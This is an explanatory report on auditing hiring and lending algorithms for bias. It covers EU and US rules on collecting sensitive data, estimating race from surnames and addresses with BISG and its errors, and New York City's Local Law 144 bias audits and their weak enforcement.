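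An auditor might avoid the condition by relying on consent instead of Article 4a. The auditor would ask applicants directly for their ethnicity, match the answers to the employer's decisions and report only totals. Because the employer would never hold the ethnicity data, applicants might be more willing to answer, and their consent might be easier to defend. Some groups might still answer less often than others.

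### Data minimisation and the reply to it

Under the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, organisations may use no more personal data than their purpose requires. A model does not need ethnicity to assess a loan application, so a privacy advocate can argue that the lender should never record it. According to the CNIL slides, someone may steal the data, people may feel watched, and the organisation may later find new uses for it. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* gives the example of a company that collects sensitive data to correct bias in recruitment and then uses it for advertising. That reuse would break both the GDPR and the AI Act, but applicants might never find out.

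Organisations that already hold such data can misuse it. The Dutch tax authority, whose fraud algorithm was discussed earlier, kept records of people's second nationality that it should have deleted and used nationality when assessing risk. The Dutch data-protection authority fined it €2.75 million in 2021. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a related risk under the AI Act, which lets vendors decide initially what the law allows, because they may interpret it inconsistently or to suit themselves.

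The usual reply is that discrimination goes uncorrected unless someone measures it. Deleting ethnicity from a model's inputs does not stop the model from disadvantaging an ethnic group, because other inputs can stand in for it. The Dutch student-grant model used a student's age, type of education and distance from their parents' home. *Sensitive data, AI discrimination and the GDPR* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) suggests testing whether these three inputs together predict ethnicity. If they do, the model may be treating ethnic groups differently. The agency can run this test only if it knows the ethnicity of some students.

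The auditors of the real system lacked that information, so they tested for bias against groups that the law does not specifically protect. Van Bekkum thinks such a test can give a first impression and may sometimes be enough. It could show that migrants in general fare worse, but an average for all migrants can hide a much larger disadvantage for people of one ethnicity.

The reply is too sweeping if taken literally. A vendor that discovers its model penalizes career breaks can remove the penalty without knowing anyone's sex or health, and auditors can find some faults by testing the model with invented applications. But without that data, the vendor would not know how large a gap remained among real applicants. Measuring the gap does not guarantee a remedy for the people affected, as the case of Amazon's recruiting tool showed.

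Data minimisation limits a company to the data its purpose requires, and measuring a gap between ethnic groups requires some data on ethnicity. The principle therefore bears more on how many people the company asks, who sees the answers and how long it keeps them than on whether it may ask at all. But not every possible bias should justify collecting sensitive data. *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, an IAPP article on an earlier draft of the Act, argues that lawmakers did not mean the exception to cover every bias, and gives trade-union membership as an example.

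The argument for collecting race, sex or health data is strongest when a model is used to assess many people, a modest sample is enough, and someone is required to act on the result. Article 4a addresses the size of the sample but does not require employers or banks to test.

### Why US lenders generally cannot ask

US credit law takes minimisation further. Regulation B generally forbids lenders from asking applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The idea is that a loan officer who does not know an applicant's race cannot hold it against them. Under the Uniform Guidelines, by contrast, US employers should keep records of applicants' race and sex.

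The European and American rules restrict different attributes:

| Attribute | GDPR Article 9 | Regulation B, for most loans other than home mortgages |
|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnic origin | Banned unless an exception applies | Lender generally may not ask |
| Religion | Banned unless an exception applies | Lender generally may not ask |
| Sex | Not covered | Lender generally may not ask, though it may offer an optional title such as Ms or Mr |
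| Age | Not covered | Lender may ask, but the rule limits how it uses the answer |
| Disability | Banned as health data unless an exception applies | Not covered, though other laws restrict medical information |

Home mortgages are the main exception. When people apply for a loan to buy or refinance their main home, Regulation B requires the lender to ask for their ethnicity, race, sex, marital status and age. Applicants may decline to answer, but if they apply in person, the lender must then note their ethnicity, race and sex as best it can from their appearance or surname. Mortgage lenders therefore have the data on these attributes that a fairness audit needs, even if some entries are guesses.

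A lender may also ask as part of a self-test, the voluntary compliance test described in the previous section. It must tell people that they need not answer, that it is asking to check its compliance with the law, and that it may not discriminate based on the answer. A car-loan company could use this exception to survey a sample of its applicants.

In 2003 the Federal Reserve, which wrote Regulation B at the time, considered letting lenders collect the data voluntarily for other loans. It kept the ban, partly because it feared that some lenders would use the data to discriminate. But in 2010 Congress ordered lenders to ask small businesses whether women or members of minorities own them. Where feasible, lenders must keep the answers from the staff who decide on the loan, much as condition (c) in the EU limits access. Regulators have repeatedly postponed this data collection.

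Regulation B has no counterpart to condition (d). A US mortgage lender can give an outside auditor its records of applicants' race under a confidentiality agreement, subject to general financial-privacy law. For car loans and credit cards, an auditor with the whole model and every loan file could still find no record of race. Lenders and regulators that test these loans usually estimate race from surnames and addresses. Separately, a 2026 amendment changed how Regulation B treats disparate impact.

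## Estimating protected attributes instead of collecting them

An auditor who has no record of applicants' race can estimate it from their surnames and addresses. The usual method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which health researchers developed in 2008 and 2009 to study racial differences in care. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator of lenders, later used it for car loans and other credit where lenders generally may not ask about race. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) tested BISG on mortgage applicants who had reported their race, and cited research that found it more accurate than surname or address alone.

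BISG soon became controversial. Regulators used it to support a $98 million penalty against the car lender Ally in 2013, and two studies of mortgage data then found that it exaggerated racial disparities. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) tried to explain why in *Fairness Under Unawareness*.

### How BISG works

BISG combines two census figures for each person:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

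The first term on the right is the share of people with that surname who belong to a given race. The second is the share of people of that race who live in that place. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to divide each product by the sum of the products for all races, which makes the probabilities add up to 100%.

Suppose there are only two groups, and 30% of people with a certain surname are Black and 70% are white. An applicant with that surname lives in an area that is home to 0.02% of the country's Black residents and 0.005% of its white residents.

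- Black: 0.30 × 0.0002 = 0.000060
- White: 0.70 × 0.00005 = 0.000035

The probability that the applicant is Black is 0.000060 / 0.000095, or 63%. The surname alone suggested a white applicant, but a Black person is four times as likely as a white person to live in that area.

Multiplying the two terms is correct only if, among people of the same race, surname gives no information about where someone lives. Relatives often share a surname and live near each other, which breaks this assumption. If several white families with the applicant's surname live in that area, 63% is too high. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes a proposed improvement that counts surnames and places together in state voter files, but only some states record voters' race.

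A common extension adds first names, which help to identify Black Americans in particular. Rare surnames are a smaller problem, because the census table covers the surnames of about 90% of voters. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) predicts race for the rest from language-model representations of their names.

### From probabilities to a disparity

An auditor still has to turn these probabilities into an approval rate for each group. One way is to assign each person to their most likely group, sometimes only if its probability exceeds a threshold such as 80%. The other is to weight each person by probability, so the applicant in the example counts as 0.63 of a Black applicant and 0.37 of a white one.

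The two methods can give very different answers. Chen and colleagues imagine a lender with 100 applicants from a high-income neighbourhood, 70 from group A and 30 from group B, and another 100 from a low-income neighbourhood, where the proportions are reversed. The auditor knows the proportions but not who belongs to which group. If the lender approves everyone in the first neighbourhood and nobody in the second, it approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 40 points. Assigning everyone to their most likely group puts the whole first neighbourhood in A and the whole second one in B, so the gap appears to be 100 points, while weighting gives the correct 40.

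Weighting works here because neighbours get the same result whichever group they belong to. In the second row below, another of Chen and colleagues' examples, group B does better than its neighbours from group A. The third row swaps the two groups' approval rates.

| Approval rates (high-income, low-income neighbourhood) | True gap in A's favour | Estimate from likeliest group | Estimate from weighting |
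|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups 100%, 0% | 40 points | 100 | 40 |
| A 70%, 20%; B 80%, 30% | 10 points | 46 | 18 |
| A 80%, 30%; B 70%, 20% | 30 points | 54 | 22 |

In the third row, weighting assigns both groups the neighbourhood's average approval rate, so it misses some of group B's disadvantage relative to its neighbours. This is a serious weakness in a fairness audit, because even a model that never uses race can treat neighbours from different groups differently, for example if their credit histories differ.

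Estimates from real lending data erred in the same directions as those in the third row. Chen and colleagues used about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 in which applicants had reported their race. The public records omit surnames, so they estimated race from neighbourhood alone, which tests only the geographic half of BISG. Assigning people to groups overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and a higher threshold increased the overstatement. Weighting understated the gaps.

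Weighting would be unbiased if the auditor could estimate race from every input the model uses, because those inputs fully determine the model's decision. The auditor would need a separate dataset linking the same inputs to race, and few auditors of car loans or credit cards are likely to have one.

Assigning each person to their most likely group can also undercount a minority. Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, compared a commercial file's labels for 6.4 million North Carolina voters with the race the voters had reported. The labels undercounted Black voters by 28.2%. Inaccurate probabilities accounted for 16.3 percentage points of this, and picking the most likely group accounted for the other 11.9. Better probabilities would reduce the second error, but would remove it only if they identified everyone's race with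 certainty. If every person in an area has a 30% probability of being Black and a 70% probability of being white, the most likely label is wrong for all of the area's Black residents.

### Bounds instead of a single estimate

*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) showed that surnames and places generally cannot determine the gap between groups, whether they are used to assign labels or weights. The paper proposed reporting the full range of gaps that fit the data.

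In the second row of the table, the lender approved 73 of the 100 applicants in the high-income neighbourhood, where 30 applicants belong to group B. Those 73 could include as few as 3 of them or all 30. The lender also approved 27 people in the low-income neighbourhood, and anywhere from none to all of them could belong to B. It therefore approved between 3 and 57 of B's 100 applicants, so the gap could be anything from 94 points in A's favour to 14 points in B's. In the first row, every decision depends only on the neighbourhood, so the only possible gap is 40 points.

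Kallus and colleagues calculated such bounds for 14,903 mortgage applications, using county, income or both as clues to race. Every range comparing one racial group with the rest contained the true gap, but all of them also included zero. Genetic data that correlate with race provided stronger clues for 4,891 patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. These data were enough to show that a dosing algorithm was less likely to recommend a high dose to Asian patients who needed one than to other patients who needed one.

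*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) obtained much narrower bounds by adding assumptions and checking them. The study analysed about 148 million US tax returns for 2014, of which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had audited about 780,000. The IRS does not record race, so the study estimated it from first names, surnames and addresses.

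They then measured the disparity in two ways. Weighting taxpayers by their estimated probability of being Black, they estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at a rate 0.81 percentage points higher than other taxpayers. They also fitted a straight line relating that probability to the audit rate and compared the line's values at probabilities of 0 and 1, which gave an estimate of 1.34 points.

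The true gap lies between these figures if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more than others with the same estimated probability of being Black, and if, among people of the same race, it audits those with a higher estimated probability more. Elzayn and colleagues matched about 2.5 million tax records to North Carolina voters who had reported their race, and found that both conditions held for taxpayers overall. They concluded that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Bounds of the kind Kallus and colleagues proposed could not show which group the IRS audited more.

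This is strong evidence that an auditor can find a large disparity without knowing each person's race. But the argument depended on a large sample of people whose race was known, and the same check was inconclusive for taxpayers who did not claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers. A lender without a comparable sample could calculate the same two figures but would not know whether the true disparity lay between them.

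### Accuracy differs between groups

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) measures how mistakes in estimated race affect an audit. The study linked 1.85 million North Carolina voters to average car-insurance premiums for people of their age and sex in their ZIP code. The method for estimating race labelled 140,072 of the 433,825 Black voters, or 32%, as white. Of the people it labelled Black, 74% were Black. That figure makes the method sound more accurate, but auditors also need to know how many Black people it missed.

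The average premium was 2.66 dollars a month higher for Black voters than for white voters using reported race, and 3.42 dollars higher using estimated race. For Asian voters, using estimated race reduced the difference from 2.04 to 1.77 dollars. Mislabelling mixes the groups, which on its own would have reduced the Black–white difference to 1.71 dollars. However, the method's mistakes varied with a neighbourhood's racial make-up, as did the premiums, and this raised the estimate by more than the mixing lowered it.

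The premiums in this dataset could differ only by ZIP code, age and sex, so the effect of place may be weaker with real individual prices. Even so, an auditor cannot assume that errors in estimated race always make a disparity look smaller. Xin and colleagues recommend using such estimates as a diagnostic tool, not a definitive measure of discrimination. *STRATA* (2025) reports that a 2024 study of small-business lending by Greenwald and colleagues found that errors in estimated race distorted measured approval gaps by up to 43%.

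Accuracy also differs between men and women of the same race. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, compared estimated and reported race for more than 38 million voters in six southern states:

| Group | Men classified correctly | Women classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 64.8% | 55.2% |
| Hispanic | 85.8% | 79.0% |
| White | 91.9% | 90.6% |
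| Black | 76.0% | 77.8% |

Many women take their husband's surname, which causes errors in the method when the husband is of another race. In North Carolina, Dasanaike was able to look up earlier surnames for some of these women. Using the earlier surname raised accuracy from 10.9% to 50.6% among Hispanic women who shared a surname with a partner of another race. A lender checking whether its model disadvantages Asian women in particular could therefore get a misleading answer, especially if those who marry outside their group differ from other Asian women in income or credit history.

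Statistical corrections help when their assumptions hold. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race Is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and three co-authors, 2025) proposes one called BIRDiE, which assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share other recorded traits. In a North Carolina test, BIRDiE reduced the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%. But surnames taken at marriage break its assumption too, and Dasanaike found that BIRDiE nearly doubled the measured difference in party support between Asian men and women.

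### Whether estimation resolves the privacy conflict

Estimation seems to avoid the privacy problem because nobody has to state their race. This largely works in US lending, where regulators themselves have used estimates. But New York City, for example, does not accept inferred demographics in the bias audits its hiring law requires.

In the EU, an estimate of someone's ethnicity may itself be special category data. Article 9 of the GDPR covers data "revealing" ethnic origin, and the Court of Justice has read the article broadly. In August 2022 it ruled on a Lithuanian law that required some people to publish declarations of their interests, including their partner's name, which can indicate a person's sexual orientation. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* explains that the Court held that data liable to reveal a sensitive trait indirectly fall under Article 9. In a later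 case about customers of an online pharmacy, according to Brooks in *May you inadvertently be processing special category data?*, the Court held that data can count as health data even if the company does not intend to use them that way.

These rulings do not turn every list of surnames into special category data. *Special data in the HR context* (2024), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, quotes guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office that organisations need not treat all names that way "in every instance". But an auditor running BISG uses names specifically to infer ethnicity. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO publishes new guidance on special category data* reports that the regulator's earlier guidance counted this as processing special category data "irrespective of the level of statistical confidence". In April 2024 the regulator stopped using certainty as a test, but said in *What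 is special category data?* that its underlying policy had not changed.

A 63% probability is therefore unlikely to be exempt from Article 9 just because it may be wrong. An EU lender would probably need consent or the permission in Article 4a to calculate such a probability for each applicant, just as it would to record the applicant's own answer. It would then have to meet the legal requirements for using sensitive data and still have less accurate information than a survey could provide.

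A more cautious version makes no estimate for any individual. If the auditor relies on place alone, weighting requires only the number of applications and approvals in each area and the area's population by ethnicity. When Elzayn and colleagues repeated their analysis using place alone, their main results barely changed. Large area totals may not be personal data. But the results would still have the same errors and wide bounds, and a lender's applicants may differ from their neighbours, as in the Dutch student-grant audit.

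*ℓBISG* (2026) notes that few places have the tables of surnames by race that BISG requires, and proposes a version that uses lists of names typical of each group instead. This could make estimation possible in more countries, though it would not change how the GDPR treats the result.

The method does not work for disability or sexual orientation, because it needs surnames and neighbourhoods that differ sharply between groups, and surnames are almost unrelated to either trait. Suppose 10% of people in one area and 20% in another have a disability. The most likely label for everyone in both areas is "not disabled", and weighting leaves bounds too wide to be useful. A gap in someone's work history might be a better clue to illness, but a hiring model may penalise the gap itself. An auditor who used the gap to infer illness would then find a disparity even if the model treated people with and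 without disabilities alike.

### Asking people to volunteer the information

A voluntary survey can cover disability and sexual orientation, and each answer is more reliable than a guess from a surname. Its main weakness is that some people don't answer. North Carolina made race an optional question on its voter registration form in 1993. In the voter file Dong and colleagues studied, 2.3 million of about 8.8 million people (26%) had not reported it. Kallus and colleagues note that US health plans also lack race data for most of their members, partly because people fear the information will lead to discrimination.

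The missing answers matter less if they are unrelated to the decisions. Suppose 1,300 people apply for a job and the employer asks for their ethnicity:

| Answer | Applicants | Advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1,000 | 300 (30%) |
| Minority | 200 | 42 (21%) |
| None | 100 | 25 (25%) |

The measured gap is 9 points. If everyone who advanced without answering belonged to the minority, and everyone rejected without answering belonged to the majority, minority applicants would be ahead by about 2 points. In the opposite case, they would be behind by 16 points. Both extremes are unlikely, but they show how much 100 missing answers can matter when the minority is small. The employer can at least compare the 25% success rate of people who did not answer with the 28.5% rate of those who did. A large difference would suggest that the missing answers are distorting the result.

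The timing of a survey affects who answers. Surveying applicants after they learn their results can hide a gap between groups, as the earlier example showed. Asking before the decision avoids this, but some applicants may worry that their answer will count against them.

Having an outside auditor collect the answers could reduce that fear. Xin and colleagues point to UK government work on data intermediaries, trusted organisations that would do this routinely. Cryptographic methods can go further by calculating the totals without showing individual answers to any one organisation.

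Surveys and estimates also work well together. An auditor could survey a random sample of applicants and use their answers to check whether about 63% of people with an estimated 63% probability of being Black are Black. The answers would also show whether the conditions behind Elzayn and colleagues' bounds hold for that lender. This would require sensitive data on far fewer people than surveying every applicant, but people who refuse to answer could still distort the check.

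## Paid independent auditors: New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, adopted in 2021 and enforced since 5 July 2023, forbids employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results. The employer or the tool's vendor normally pays for the audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calls the law the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

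### What makes an auditor independent

An auditor can be independent of a company in ownership, payment and access. It is independent in ownership if it has no stake in the company and doesn't work there. It is independent in payment if its income doesn't depend on pleasing the company, which may hire another auditor the next year if displeased. It is independent in access if it can get the evidence it wants, not just what the company selects.

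New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, set out the rules for auditors in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). An auditor must be capable of "objective and impartial judgment" and must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, it may not have an employment relationship with the employer or the vendor, or a significant financial interest in either. The client may choose the auditor and pay the fee. The department does not approve auditors, according to its guidance for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

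*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which describes the method of the auditing firm BABL AI, accepts two meanings of independence. Either the auditor has no contract with the company, or the company pays for the audit under rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest, as in financial auditing.

### From the tool to the published ratio

The law covers a tool only if it uses machine learning, statistics or a similar technique to produce a prediction or classification, such as a score or a ranking. It applies only when the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives equal weight to a model's score, a written test and a recruiter's rating is therefore not covered, even though the score will often determine who gets the job. The law covers screening applicants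 but not searching a résumé database for people to invite to apply.

The employer must make sure the tool is audited, even if it bought the tool from a vendor. The vendor may hire the auditor and let its customers rely on the result.

The auditor must normally use historical data, meaning records from the tool's real use. These can come from many employers hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer may rely on such a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data, meaning any other data. The department has not defined statistical significance or set standards for test data, but the published summary must state where the data came from.

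Auditors may not estimate applicants' race or sex. This rules out BISG and its errors, but an employer that never asked applicants for this information cannot compare groups using its own records. The department's guidance directs such an employer to other employers' records or to test data.

The auditor calculates impact ratios from selection rates if the tool selects people, and from "scoring rates" if it scores them. A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above the median of the whole sample. The auditor calculates the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two, such as Black women. If a group makes up less than 2% of the data, the auditor may leave out its impact ratio but must still report its size and its selection or scoring rate.

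The median may be far from the score an employer requires. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median, so the published ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and 130 of them are men, the men's rate is 13% and the women's is 7%. The ratio at the cutoff that decides who gets an interview is therefore 0.54, but the employer need not publish it.

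The employer posts the summary in the employment section of its website, directly or through a link. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, each group's size, rate and ratio, and the number of people whose sex or race was unknown. The employer must keep the summary posted until six months after it last uses the tool.

The law sets no minimum for the ratios that employers must publish. The city's rules include a sample audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In that sample, 75% of the 16 Hispanic men scored above the median, compared with 25% of the 12 Asian women, a ratio of 0.33. Groups that small prove little, but the law would require nothing further of an employer even if they were large. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, and a separate city agency, the Commission on Human Rights, handles complaints under the city's own anti-discrimination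 laws.

The law also gives the auditor no right to see or run the model. When an audit uses historical data, the auditor needs only outcome access, because every figure can be calculated from a spreadsheet of results and demographic answers.

### What employers published

Wright and colleagues searched employers' websites soon after the law took effect and had found 13 audit reports by the time they wrote their paper. Many employers had posted these where applicants would struggle to find them. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered. They called this situation "null compliance".

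*Auditing the Audits* (2025), by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, is a larger study. Two of its six authors work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on hiring discrimination. Over about 18 months, the team searched for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit, although an industry report found that more than 98% use software to track applicants. The law does not cover all such software, so the difference does not show how many companies violated it.

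Of the 44 reports, 75% used historical data, 16% used test data, and 9% were unclear about which they used. Some of the test data had no apparent connection to the tool. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and another's test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

Historical data could also be uninformative when employers pooled it. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of HireVue tools that contained many identical figures, probably because the audits drew on the same analysis. The law allows pooling, but someone applying to one of these companies cannot tell how much of the data came from that company.

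At least one impact ratio was below 0.80 in 53% of the audits. A full audit reports 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations), so it can easily include a low one even if low ratios are rare. In the smaller sample that Wright and colleagues collected, about 4% of ratios were 0.80 or lower. If each of 23 ratios independently had a 4% chance of falling short, 61% of audits would contain at least one that did. None of the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparisons by sex alone.

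Missing demographic data were a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *a* people in a group applied, *s* of them advanced, and *x* further applicants are of unknown race, the group's true selection rate lies in this range:

s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

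Another sample audit in the city's rules illustrates this. Of 390 Black applicants, 170 advanced, and the impact ratio compared with white applicants is 0.84. A further 250 people are of unknown sex or race. If all of them were Black, the advancement rate for Black applicants would be 27% (170/640) if none of the 250 advanced and 66% (420/640) if all did. With the white applicants' rate held at 52%, the ratio could be anything from 0.51 to 1.27.

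When Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits, they found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80, the minimum under the four-fifths rule. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

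They also describe earlier interviews by Groves and co-authors with firms that carry out these audits. The auditors had serious difficulty getting the data they thought they needed, and feared that the law's vagueness would let dishonest companies pick favourable data. Groves and co-authors also read the public comments on the draft rules and concluded that industry lobbying had influenced the definition of a covered tool and the omission of age, disability and pregnancy.

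### Enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. In a report published on 2 December 2025, the Comptroller called that enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

Hoodline (2026) reports that the department relied mainly on complaints and received only two about hiring tools in the period. When the Comptroller's staff tried to complain through the city's 311 phone line, most of their calls never reached the department, and an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. Timko and Schmidt describe these calls in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under the law.

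The department had also checked 32 companies. It found one violation, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how companies posted the results. All 32 companies had published an audit, so neither count includes employers that published nothing.

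The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to check that employers renew their audits each year, to get technical help in reviewing them, and to ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, to study why so few people complain, or to investigate all 17 potential violations.

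New leadership may change that policy. Sam Levine, previously a senior official at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in early 2026. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. The law firm advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws in a speech shortly before a city council hearing in October.

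The audit requirements have not changed. The department's web page on the law still refers employers to the 2023 rules. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect city employees, but does not change private employers' duties. Hoodline reports that a council bill introduced in May 2026 would create an AI office with an online complaint portal.

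### Two audits of Eightfold

Eightfold sells software that scores job applicants. In 2026 BABL AI audited two of its products under Local Law 144, and Eightfold published the figures in *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026) and *AI Interviewer, audited for bias. Published in full* (2026). The Matching Model rates an applicant's fit for a role from zero to five stars. AI Interviewer asks candidates questions and helps assess their answers.

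| | Matching Model | AI Interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Data on sex | 23.8 million real assessments; sex unknown in another 75.0 million (76%) | 1,645 real candidates; sex unknown for another 1,235 (43%) |
| Data on race | 15.5 million real assessments; race unknown in another 85.6 million (85%) | 1,666 synthetic candidates |
| Lowest ratio by sex | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Lowest ratio by race | 0.94 | 0.96 |
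| Lowest ratio for a combination | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Who ran the tests | Eightfold | Eightfold |
| BABL AI's opinion | Pass | Pass |

The Matching Model audit used two years of real records with self-reported sex and race. Its figures are good evidence that, across all employers combined, the model did not produce large gaps among people who answered. But a single employer with 10,000 of the 24 million applicants could have a ratio of 0.50 without visibly changing the overall figures.

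People who did not state their sex could change the result only if they differed a good deal from those who did. If half of the 75 million people of unknown sex were women, about 60% of the women in that group but only about 44% of the men would have to reach the median score for the overall ratio to fall just below 0.80. Among people who stated their sex, the figures were 63% and 61%. A difference as large as 60% to 44% seems unlikely, but the audit cannot rule it out.

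The city's rules count people who score above the median, whereas Eightfold also counts those who score exactly the median. With only 11 possible star ratings, many applicants may have that score. Suppose 35% of men score above the median and 25% score exactly the median, compared with 27% and 33% of women. By Eightfold's method, both groups have a rate of 60% and the ratio is 1.00, but by the city's definition the ratio is 0.77.

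Eightfold had too few real records to test AI Interviewer for racial bias, so it had a language model play job candidates based on 12 personas, with names that signaled each candidate's race and sex. Like the matched pairs discussed earlier, this test can show whether the interviewer reacts to a name, but not whether real candidates of different races do equally well. The language model may not reproduce differences in how these candidates talk about their work.

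Eightfold also tested AI Interviewer for age bias. The law does not require this test, although age is the basis of the collective claim in Mobley v. Workday. People over forty did slightly better than younger candidates. However, Eightfold had inferred the ages, and only 121 of the 2,880 candidates were in the older group.

BABL AI's framework distinguishes direct assessment, in which the auditor tests the system, from indirect verification, in which the company does the testing and the auditor checks its evidence. Indirect verification is more efficient for large companies with their own testing teams, but direct assessment protects better against rubber-stamping. Because Eightfold ran the tests, these audits resemble indirect verification. For the section on risk, BABL AI looked at Eightfold's list of risks and meeting minutes, and heard from the staff responsible.

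The law sets no pass mark, so BABL AI used its own criteria, and both products passed on disparate impact, governance and risk assessment. A pass on governance means Eightfold had named someone responsible for bias, defined the duties and carried them out. Eightfold says the audits do not certify either product as free of bias. The audits also do not establish whether the law covers the products.

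Eightfold apparently paid for the audits. It says that BABL AI's fees do not depend on the opinion, and that the fee for the Matching Model audit was fixed. This removes any direct reward for a favourable opinion, but an auditor may still want the client's business the following year.

### What the law gains and loses by relying on paid auditors

Audits under Local Law 144 require little from companies. Several employers can share one audit, and the auditor needs no code, weights or training data, so a vendor can hardly refuse an audit on trade-secret grounds. The public also gets figures that companies would otherwise keep private. Workday, for instance, claimed privilege over its internal bias tests but not over its Spotlight audit under this law.

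More than half of the published audits contain a ratio below 0.80, so clients cannot always buy a favourable result. Gerchick and colleagues could criticise the audits in such detail only because the law required employers to publish them.

Some employers responded by giving up the tools, even though the city was not enforcing the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Giving up the tools may have protected some applicants from a biased model, but it may also have returned them to recruiters whose decisions nobody audits.

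The most obvious weakness is that the client chooses the auditor. Gerchick and colleagues found an auditor that gave tools a "pass" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything. The lack of failures is suspicious but not conclusive, because companies with good results are more likely to publish, and a company that expects to fail may fix its tool first.

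The law's scope is a bigger problem. An employer that finds a ratio of 0.70 can give the model's score no more weight than a recruiter's rating and conclude that the law no longer applies. It then doesn't have to publish its results, and outsiders cannot check how recruiters actually use the score. An employer that does publish gives potential plaintiffs evidence, so while enforcement is weak, complying with the law is riskier than avoiding it.

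Missing data would limit even an auditor with no interest in pleasing the client. An auditor chosen and paid by the city would still not know the race of 85% of the people in Eightfold's records.

### Accredited and assigned auditors

Companies listed on US stock exchanges also pay their financial auditors, so payment by the client does not by itself make an audit worthless. BABL AI modelled its framework on financial auditing and says it meets the definition of independence in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the US law on corporate accounting. Its lead auditors hold certificates from ForHumanity, an organisation that trains and certifies AI auditors.

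The comparison is weaker in other respects. Financial auditors apply agreed accounting standards, while the framework acknowledges that AI auditing has no agreed standards or official certification bodies. An employer may avoid an audit by deciding that a tool's score matters less than another hiring criterion, but a listed company cannot avoid one by treating its accounts as less important. A financial auditor can ask a bank to confirm a balance, but a bias auditor has no equivalent way to confirm an applicant's race.

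The framework proposes standard training and accreditation for auditors, a professional code, and public criteria for each audit. These measures would probably have prevented the audit that used random scores, but an employer could still choose the most lenient accredited firm. The framework lists safeguards that others have suggested against such conflicts of interest, including bans on selling other services to audit clients, legal liability for false assurance, and government selection of the auditor.

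If the city assigned an accredited auditor and charged the employer a set fee, the auditor would have no reason to fear losing the client. The city would have to pay to run the system, and firms might object to showing their records to an auditor they had not chosen, particularly one that also works for a competitor. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules could address most of that objection.

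Gerchick and colleagues focus on what the audits contain. They want auditors to have more access to models, for example by running tests remotely without seeing the weights. Auditors should also report how far missing data could change each ratio, and measure gaps at the scores employers actually use. These changes would improve the figures no matter who chose the auditor, and the last two need no access to the model.

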